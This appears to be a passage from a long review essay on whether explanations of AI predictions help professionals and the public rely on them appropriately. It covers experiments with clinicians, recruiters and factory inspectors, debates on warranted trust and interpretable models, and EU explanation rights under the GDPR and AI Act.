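The supporting explanations, too, could have succeeded partly because participants had to spend 15 seconds with the advice before answering. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a delay at moments of low trust by showing a message that the AI was thinking, and it didn't help. But this message came before the advice, when participants had nothing new to think about.

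Each group had only 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses. The comparisons at moments of low or high trust are also not fully randomised, because an explanation on one question could affect whether a person trusted the AI on the next. Even if the method works, a designer would have to know how much each user trusts the system at every moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from people's behaviour, but could not do so accurately enough. A bank could ask its loan officers to rate their trust after every application, but they would probably soon tire of it.

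### Combined results of many experiments

Two meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of separate experiments, examined whether explanations improve people's decisions on average. The first, by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, found that AI help improved performance but that predictions with explanations helped no more than predictions alone, according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

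Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* paper and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. According to a summary on the Big Medium blog, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference across more than 300 measured effects. In one of its examples, people were less accurate than the AI and poor at deciding when to trust it, so involving them made the results worse.

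Complementary performance, which means doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone, is a demanding standard. In Alufaisan and colleagues' income task, AI predictions made people more accurate, but almost everyone still did worse than the AI. This result doesn't meet the standard, although the AI clearly helped. Whether that help is enough depends on the alternative. If the law requires a loan officer to make the final decision, the bank can't replace her with the more accurate system.

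Bansal and colleagues' participants did meet the standard when they saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. This doesn't contradict the average, because the researchers deliberately chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. When an AI is right far more often than its users, most of their overrides are likely to be errors.

Accuracy results averaged across experiments also can't show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. If explanations make people more likely to agree with an AI, they raise accuracy when the AI is good and lower it when the AI is bad. The average effect on accuracy could therefore be near zero even if explanations changed what people did in every experiment.

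Some explanations may also be more useful than the averages show. If few of the combined experiments tested explanations that people could use to check the advice, any benefit from such explanations would barely affect the average.

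## Do professionals respond to explanations differently?

Unlike most of the participants described so far, the loan officer knows lending and could lose her job over a bad decision. Someone like her might read an explanation more critically and notice when its reasons don't fit the case.

Doctors are the main professionals tested, and they have mostly responded to explanations as members of the public do. Explanations seldom help them reject wrong advice, and written explanations can make them accept more wrong advice. The clearest exception is a factory experiment in which heatmaps helped inspectors catch nearly all of an AI's mistakes, but this seems to be due more to the task than to the inspectors' expertise. The experiments from before 2025 tested older AI systems.

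### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 real X-rays. For every image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or absent. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Those who finished in the top fifth earned double pay.

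Averaged over all the cases, explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with only a text explanation than with text and a heatmap together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with only a heatmap. When the AI was right but its explanation contained a lot of errors, text had an advantage of about 6 points. Both results fit a general tendency to agree with text explanations, whether or not they were correct.

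Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, which is separate from whether it accurately described how the model reached its diagnosis. An explanation can correctly locate a shadow on the lung even when the diagnosis is wrong. When the AI was wrong but its written explanation scored in the upper half for correctness, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

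Text and heatmaps together worked best when right advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice with a poor one. In those cases, participants were 4.5 to 7.1 points more accurate with both than in the other three conditions. Designers can't arrange this match directly, because they would have to know when the AI is wrong. But the AI's wrong suggestions generally came with poorer explanations, so the combined format may be worth trying elsewhere.

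The participants' preferences would have been a poor guide. They ranked text first and heatmaps last, below no explanation. They also thought the version with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the version with text, although all four versions were equally accurate by design.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read written case descriptions that included test results and a chest X-ray, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They diagnosed two patients without AI, three with help from a standard model and three with help from a systematically biased model. About half of the participants also saw image-based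 explanations.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the AI moved them from that figure, in percentage points:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model caused an 11-point drop, and explanations recovered about 2 of those points, a gain that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes a useful benefit, but not one large enough to reverse the full drop.

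The clinicians had a fair chance to notice the bias, because the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Most of Ribeiro and colleagues' students recognized the wolf classifier's flaw once they had explanations, but they had studied machine learning and the researchers had asked them how the classifier worked, while the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. A doctor who sees a highlighted bone may assume that the AI has found something useful there.

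Brain surgeons gained little from heatmaps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a heatmap. Only the first increase was significant.

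### Radiologists and a language model

The most favourable medical result for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases that a medical journal had published as puzzles. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4, a language model well behind today's best, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

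Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its single diagnosis. However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right on 80% of the cases in that format and on 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also got more accurate advice.

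Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation format from the effect of the AI being correct. The step-by-step group still did better when they controlled statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They reasonably object that this second check discards the cases where the AI's help mattered most. The size of the explanation's own effect remains uncertain.

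The paper says step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors, but the figures for wrong advice don't support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time if they saw its reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw hardly any. With the ranked list, they repeated a wrong first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, even though the list also offered four alternatives and doctors are taught to consider alternatives to avoid settling on an answer too soon. These rates are based on very few cases, though, because GPT-4 gave only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format, and the cases it got wrong differed somewhat between formats.

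### Prescribing without a known right answer

Many professional decisions have no known correct answer to check against. Intensive-care doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, vary widely in how much fluid they prescribe and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 of these doctors 16 patient vignettes each. The doctors saw the patient's details either alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the facts that had influenced them most.

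The AI's suggestion changed doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with what doctors prescribed for the same patients without help. When the suggestion came with an explanation, the average change was 85 ml an hour. For the blood-pressure drug, the change was the same with or without an explanation. Since nobody could say which doses were correct, the experiment could not measure the AI's accuracy or whether doctors responded differently to right and wrong advice. It shows only that adding an explanation did not increase the advice's influence.

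Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone open to persuasion. Some doctors also complained that the facts on the list made no physiological sense. This is a problem for designers because an AI is most valuable when it finds patterns that doctors have missed, but an explanation based on such a pattern is likely to look wrong to them.

The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 on average, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. Experts' ratings were no better than other people's at predicting how closely the rater would follow the advice.

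### Whether experience makes a difference

Experience can affect trust without making people much better at judging advice. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) had 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists in Siena read 20 real electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). A simulated AI proposed a diagnosis for each and was right 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote its explanations, 40% of which were wrong or not fully relevant.

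The residents trusted AI for this task significantly more at the end than at the start, while the specialists' trust hardly changed. Everyone saw explanations, so the residents may have been responding to the advice itself, which was more accurate than the average reader. The researchers also made sure that the first five diagnoses and explanations were correct.

Readers who had a higher opinion of the explanations also changed their diagnoses more often. The correlation was 0.52 for changes from wrong to right, which was significant, and 0.39 for changes from right to wrong, which was not. Cabitza and colleagues warn of a "white-box paradox", in which an explanation that seems to make a system transparent misleads people because it is clear and reassuring. Correct explanations were not significantly more influential than wrong ones, though the results don't prove that the paradox occurred.

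Professionals with less expertise sometimes have more to gain from explanations. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks With Explanations*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked with a sleep technician to design explanations based on the brain-wave patterns technicians look for. Nine technicians tested the system on real recordings. Those with less than five years' experience improved from 56.8 to 60.6 on a 100-point measure of accuracy, a difference that just reached statistical significance. With so few people, one or two technicians could have accounted for this result. In a 2023 study of chest X-rays by Susanne Gaube and others, doctors who were not radiologists also benefited from explanations when the advice was correct.

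In Nagendran and colleagues' study of intensive-care doctors, years of experience were almost unrelated to how closely the doctors followed the AI. Perhaps experience matters more in tasks such as reading electrocardiograms, where there are right answers that people gradually learn to recognise. A hospital or bank can't assume that senior staff will notice what junior staff miss because of an explanation.

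### Recruiters

Recruitment is closer to the loan officer's work because it also involves judging people from a file. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which participants decided whether applicants were suitable to manage quality control at a car company. Each participant read 16 fictional CVs, half of them from suitable applicants. The accompanying advice was right 75% of the time.

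One experiment tested 242 people who worked in human resources, but it didn't include explanations of the advice. They made the right decision 68% of the time without advice, 71% after right advice and 56% after wrong advice. Students in a matching experiment scored 68%, 73% and 58%. The professionals were just as vulnerable to wrong advice as the students, but they were mostly young and had about three years' experience on average.

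Because the two groups had behaved so similarly, Cecil and colleagues tested explanations only on students, some of whom had worked in human resources. In two experiments, the explanation was a heatmap of the CV. In another, bars showed how far the applicant met each requirement and turned green for those fully met. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. Its last two columns combine people who saw explanations with those who saw advice alone.

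| | No advice | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | After right advice | After wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV (328 people) | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Heatmap, no time limit (143 people) | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Bars (320 people) | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

Explanations did not significantly improve decisions, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. In the three experiments, they multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.26, 0.75 and 1.07 after wrong advice, and by about 0.96, 1.22 and 1.12 after right advice. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, as they would if explanations had no effect.

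The bars' failure is the most surprising, because the researchers had chosen them to make mistakes easy to see. If every bar was green but the AI called the applicant unsuitable, something had to be wrong. But after wrong advice, the bars made people more confident in their decisions without improving them. Experienced recruiters might use the bars better, but we can't tell from these experiments.

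### Why heatmaps helped factory inspectors

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) obtained much better results from heatmaps in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. In 2021 they tested 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. The workers inspected real photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and had about ten seconds for each. An AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 suggested a defect. Half the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where the board seemed to differ from a good one.

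In 2024 the researchers repeated the design with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 real chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. In both experiments they measured performance by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faulty and good boards, or on X-rays with and without lesions. An inspector who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

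| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** (AI's balanced accuracy: 95.6%) | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Followed right predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| **Radiologists** (AI's balanced accuracy: 82.2%) | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed right predictions | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 57.7% | 50.8% |

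The factory workers with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and rejected more of its wrong ones, without taking longer. Nearly three-quarters of them did better than the AI alone.

The radiologists' overall improvement was also significant, but it came from agreeing with the AI more often. Heatmaps made them more likely to accept its right predictions and, if anything, less likely to overrule its wrong ones. The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps. The gain came entirely from X-rays without lesions, where their success rate rose from about 68% to 77%. Fewer false alarms would spare healthy patients unnecessary scans, but this improvement doesn't show that heatmaps helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

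Expertise doesn't explain the factory result, because Mechanical Turk participants gained about as much from heatmaps on the same task. Their balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, and the share of defects they caught rose by 11.3 points, compared with 11.0.

The task probably explains it. A worker who sees a low score knows that something may be wrong somewhere on a crowded circuit board, but has ten seconds to find it. A heatmap shows where to look, so the worker can quickly verify the advice by checking whether a component is missing there. Senoner and colleagues say that the heatmap contained no extra information from the AI's point of view, since the predictions were the same. But the location was new information for the worker, and it was as much about the board as about the model.

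A heatmap of an X-ray also gives a location, but the radiologist may still have to interpret what is there. A faint shadow could be a lesion, a blood vessel or nothing important. The loan officer's problem is even harder, because nothing in an application shows directly whether the applicant will repay.

The results on wrong advice also depend on very few images. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it made five mistakes in each experiment (two missed defects or lesions and three false alarms). Its mistakes on the circuit boards may have been unusually obvious, since workers overruled 86% of them even without heatmaps. Neither experiment included a group without AI, so neither can show whether people with the AI did better than people alone.

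### Evidence from working clinics and firms

Very little research has tested explanations on professionals during their normal work. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it examined (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Those eight included some prospective deployments, but also surveys and experiments with non-experts. In September 2026, another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, still called for prospective studies of clinicians that compare predictions alone with predictions plus explanations.

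Experiments can test clinicians in ways that a working hospital could hardly allow. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses first without AI, then with an AI's suggested dose, and finally with an explanation as well. In 10 cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones to check whether the clinicians believed the AI blindly.

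Recent work on hiring and staff scheduling doesn't fill the gap. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested three kinds of explanation on 410 human-resources managers in Germany, but measured how well they understood a recruiting system, not whether they followed it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) measured behaviour using a prototype. Participants valued the explanations and looked at them, though three missed them completely. The explanations did not significantly change how many recommendations participants accepted.

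Some simulations are now quite realistic. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2025), doctors examined a mannequin and gave their prescriptions to a researcher who played the bedside nurse. In another physical simulation, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of 228 trials after seeing an AI's suggestion. But simulations last a few hours at most, and participants know that no real patient is at risk.

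It therefore can't show what happens when explanations become routine. Participants in an experiment usually get an explanation whether they want one or not, and Kayser and colleagues asked theirs to rate each one, partly to make them read it. At work, people can ignore explanations. A clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, expected to open one only if the AI's assessment of a patient differed from their own. That is a sensible way to save time, but the clinician wouldn't read the explanation when they and the AI made the same mistake.

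Familiarity could also make people more sceptical. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from scans with an AI's help. Their comfort with using such a model in their practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 during the study. Nobody knows whether their comfort would have recovered after a year of good predictions or kept falling.

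Doctors also face no liability in simulated cases. In practice, a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI or follows its bad advice may have to defend that decision to a hospital or a court. An explanation might matter more under that pressure, because it gives her something to write in the patient's record. She might check the reasons more carefully, or she might accept wrong advice more easily because it comes with a ready-made justification. Experiments in which mistakes have no consequences can't show which is more common.

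The effect of workload is equally uncertain. Kayser and colleagues' participants took 36 seconds per X-ray without an explanation and 43 with text and a heatmap. Those seven extra seconds would add nearly 12 minutes to the day of a doctor who reads 100 X-rays. The factory workers and Senoner and colleagues' radiologists were no slower with heatmaps, but they worked through a prepared set of images without interruptions. A doctor in a busy clinic may not have the extra time, and she is most likely to keep using explanations she can check at a glance.

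## Should explanations aim at trust at all?

More trust in an AI system is worth having only if the system deserves it, and an explanation can raise trust even when the system doesn't. Some researchers therefore want explanations to produce only well-founded trust, while others want them to help people check or challenge what an AI tells them. An applicant who has been refused a loan may want an explanation without caring whether it makes him trust the bank.

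### Getting good systems used

The case for raising trust is that people ignore some accurate systems. If a hospital's AI detects a disease better than its doctors do, a doctor who distrusts it will miss cases she could have caught. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, note that few hospitals use such systems. They quote Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, who, like MYCIN's developers, expect people to trust a prediction and act on it more readily if someone can explain the reasons for it.

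Some experiments support this. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept right answers, and Srinivasan and Thomason reduced under-reliance by showing supporting explanations to people with low trust. But explanations often also make people accept more wrong answers, and seeing how an AI's predictions turn out can encourage people to use it more than explanations do, as in Ahn and colleagues' speed-dating experiments.

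The hospital also has to know that its system deserves trust before it encourages doctors to trust it. It learns this by testing the system on patients whose diagnoses it already knows, and it could simply show the doctors the results. Ferrario and Loi think it is a mistake to consider an explainable model with limited testing more reliable than an unexplained one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases. They accept that doctors may find test results harder to believe without an explanation. An explanation could help doctors believe the results, but the results would still be the reason to trust the system.

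### Warranted trust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that only warranted trust is worth pursuing. They call a system trustworthy if it can keep a "contract", which is something specific that people expect of it, such as predicting defaults accurately or not discriminating by race. A person's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would change if the system became more or less able to keep the contract.

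Their example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a well-designed screen. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better models and better-looking screens, so a polished screen often accompanies a good model. But if the loan officer trusts the system because of its screen, she will trust it just as much after someone makes its predictions worse.

The officer's trust may still be at the right level. As *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out, appropriate trust need not be warranted. If the bank's system is accurate, she loses nothing by trusting it for a bad reason. But she is at risk if its predictions later get worse, perhaps because a recession changes which borrowers repay, since nothing on the screen will warn her.

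A persuasive explanation can work in the same way. A language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer, so someone who trusts answers because their explanations read well would trust wrong ones too. Technical knowledge may not prevent this, since Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Harmanpreet Kaur and others in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust in models.

Explanations can also produce warranted trust or warranted distrust. Most of the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study distrusted the wolf classifier once they learned that it relied on snow, and they were right to. Jacovi and colleagues add that an explanation can make a system useful by showing when it is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives the right yes-or-no advice on 45 of 50 established businesses but only 5 of 50 new ventures. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than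 tossing a coin. If an explanation reveals this pattern, the loan officer can follow the advice on established businesses, do the opposite on new ventures and get 90 of the 100 cases right.

To find out how much of people's trust in a system is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring that trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring the trust again. De Brito Duarte and colleagues' mushroom game came close to this, because the same players used an accurate model and a degraded one. Much of the players' trust responded to accuracy, but the extra trust that came with LIME charts did not, so it looks unwarranted. However, the charts also made players' choices depend more on accuracy, which the test would miss if it were applied only to questionnaire answers.

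Ferrario and Loi raise two objections to making warranted trust the standard. The standard may be too strict, because unwarranted trust could occasionally benefit everyone involved. It is also incomplete, because trust can respond to a system's quality and still be too high. For example, a slight improvement in a poor system could raise the officer's trust from 8 to 9 out of 10, which is too high for a system that is still poor.

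### Trusting and checking

Ferrario and Loi define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. In their account, an explanation contributes to trust only if it gives the user good reason to believe the AI is reliable and this belief leads her to monitor it less.

They doubt that explanations can do either for the person using the AI. An explanation describes how a prediction came about but doesn't show how often such predictions are right. A doctor who studies an explanation before deciding whether to accept a diagnosis is checking the AI, which she would have no need to do if she trusted it fully.

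One could object that checking a system's explanations now may justify trusting it later. A doctor who has read 200 explanations without finding a fault might reasonably read fewer next month. Ferrario and Loi reply that explanations can justify more trust in future only by helping developers fix the system, and that ordinary tests must then show whether it has become more reliable.

This reply relies too heavily on tests. Ribeiro and colleagues' religion classifier did well on its test posts but badly on web pages, because it had learned accidental clues. An explanation could reveal that problem before anyone had web pages to test it on. When test cases differ from those a system will handle in use, sound explanations give some extra evidence that the system is reliable.

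Ferrario and Loi see a larger role for explanations when the public has to trust a person and an AI working together. They imagine an experienced dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion. She hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate on average than doctors like her. A heatmap then shows that the pixels that most affected the AI's answer are far from the lesion, which gives her a reason to follow her own judgement. Because she doesn't fully trust the AI and checks its advice, her patients have less need to check her decisions, which is part of why the public can trust the two together.

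Ferrario and Loi acknowledge that whether this happens in practice is an empirical question. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a similar opportunity to spot a biased model's mistakes, but explanations did not clearly reduce the harm the model caused. The Siemens factory workers behaved more like the imaginary dermatologist, but they could quickly compare the heatmap with the circuit board.

These results also weaken Ferrario and Loi's suggestion that patients, who can rarely find out how often a particular doctor makes mistakes with an AI's help, could treat the availability of explanations as a sign of reliability. Explanations seldom help people catch an AI's errors, so patients would often be wrong to find them reassuring.

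### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin would replace black-box models in high-stakes decisions with models that people can understand. These models can still be wrong, but they don't need a separate explanation that might misdescribe them. She worries that explaining black-box models will encourage organisations to keep using them.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, connects this habit to the field's history. Machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and choosing advertisements, where a few errors matter little, but in high-stakes decisions even one error may be too many. The paper questions whether such decisions ever require a black box, and criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build a readable model.

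One reply is that the black box may be more accurate, as it was in Pratama and Tseng's comparison. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, whose work Ferrario and Loi discuss, argue that people can be justified in believing an opaque system's results if it reliably produces correct ones. They were not specifically answering Rudin, but their argument challenges her view that understanding is necessary, and it would hold even if readable models were only slightly less accurate. By the same reasoning, a patient can sensibly take a drug that has worked in good trials even if nobody knows how it works.

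The analogy holds only if the tests are good. Researchers in a drug trial can follow patients until they recover, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. With a readable model, the bank could look for bad rules that its data can't reveal. For example, it might find that the model treats a short employment history as proof of unreliability, even for applicants who have just left university.

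Experiments give less support to the idea that readable models will improve each decision. The exact rules in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment did not significantly improve people's accuracy, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing how a model worked could make people less likely to notice its large errors. Ferrario and Loi observe that a decision tree with a thousand nodes is hardly more readable than a black box. However, a specialist can still find a bad rule before the bank starts using the model, and this may be the best argument for Rudin's approach.

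### When the two sides have opposed interests

A bank and its loan officer both want accurate predictions. But a refused applicant wants grounds to challenge the decision, while the bank wants it to stand. Ulrike von Luxburg and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that post-hoc explanations don't work when interests conflict in this way.

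They point out that a model represents the world coarsely and incompletely. A human lender could tell the applicant that his lease ends too soon for the business to become profitable. If the model has no data about the lease, an explanation of its decision can't include that reason, however important it is. Even for the information the model does have, there is no single true explanation, so a bank can choose a method and settings that produce one that is hard to contest.

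The bank wouldn't have to lie. If applicants were likely to object to being penalised for renting, the bank could use SHAP, which ranked home ownership much lower than LIME did in Pratama and Tseng's results. With counterfactuals, it could tell an applicant that a higher income would have changed the result and leave out that a different postcode would have too. Von Luxburg and colleagues think a provider has enough choice to produce incontestable explanations without manipulating a particular method.

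A regulator could reduce this freedom by prescribing the method in advance, though it would still have to make some arbitrary choices. It could also test the model directly, for example by changing only the postcode on thousands of applications. The applicant can't run such a test himself, so he would depend on someone with access to the bank's system.

The experiments on AI advice are barely relevant to this dispute, because their participants were users trying to reach the right answer, not people contesting a decision about themselves. They do suggest that deception would work. In Danry and colleagues' study, false verdicts were more persuasive when they came with false reasons the researchers had selected.

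### Explanations for people who don't need to trust

Even when a decision is hard to explain to an opponent, the opponent still needs an explanation. Suppose the bank has mistakenly recorded another man's default under the applicant's name. If the applicant learns that the record counted against him, he can have it corrected and ask for a new decision. The explanation has helped him even if he now trusts the bank less. Its value to him also doesn't depend on whether it would have improved the loan officer's judgement, so results on how people rely on AI advice give little reason to withhold it.

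Developers can also use explanations to find faults, as Ribeiro and colleagues' participants did when they repaired the religion classifier. For this use, the relevant experimental result is whether people find and fix real errors, not whether they feel more confident. Explanations may expose possible discrimination too. The gender highlights in the experiment Gallaga describes did not help people correct individual decisions, but they might prompt an auditor to test the whole system for bias.

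### What European law requires

The European Union requires some explanations, mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act of 2024. None of the provisions below makes trust the criterion for an adequate explanation.

| Provision | Who benefits | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | The person about whom an automated system decides | Meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences | May 2018 |
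| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation that uses a high-risk system | Enough transparency to interpret the output and use it appropriately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee a high-risk system | A design that lets them understand its limits, guard against over-reliance and override it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 |

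Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. If a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Only the regulation's introductory recitals, which are not binding in themselves, explicitly mention a right to an explanation of the decision reached.

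The EU's highest court clarified these rights in a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. According to its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, an operator refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment told her little except that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the values assigned to her and a list of other scores to check them against.

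The Court of Justice ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The explanation is meant to help the person understand and challenge the decision. The phrase "actually applied" also suggests that the explanation must be faithful to the procedure the company used, not just plausible.

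Companies can't withhold information simply by claiming it is a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. This partly answers von Luxburg and colleagues' objection, because someone other than the company can examine what it wants to leave out.

These duties may still apply when a person signs off on the decision. The Court had already ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further and covers decisions based on AI output even when a person makes the final choice, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide by Agent Liability EU. The loan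 officer's applicants could therefore qualify.

In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the AI Act's duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety laws. The earlier date applies to credit assessment, according to the *National Law Review*. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

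The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which formally took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain, because it applies to high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them don't yet apply. The high-risk rules also include an exception for existing systems. If a private bank starts using a lending system before those rules take effect, they will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. The GDPR's rights continue in the meantime.

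The Omnibus also makes it easier to look for discrimination. Developers and users of AI systems may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. A bank that learned from an explanation that postcodes affected its decisions could use such data to measure whether this disadvantaged an ethnic group, which the explanation alone couldn't show.

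The Act's requirements for staff knowledge of AI have also changed. Organisations originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who used AI knew enough about it. They now have to support staff in developing that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. In *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Future of Privacy Forum interprets this as a weaker duty.

That knowledge is most important for Article 14, the provision to which the behavioural results are most relevant. The article is meant to enable people to notice when an AI is wrong, but in most experiments explanations did little to help them do so. A bank could give its loan officer a clear explanation and the power to override the system, and she might still follow its wrong advice. To find out whether her oversight works, the bank would have to test her on cases where it knows the AI is wrong.
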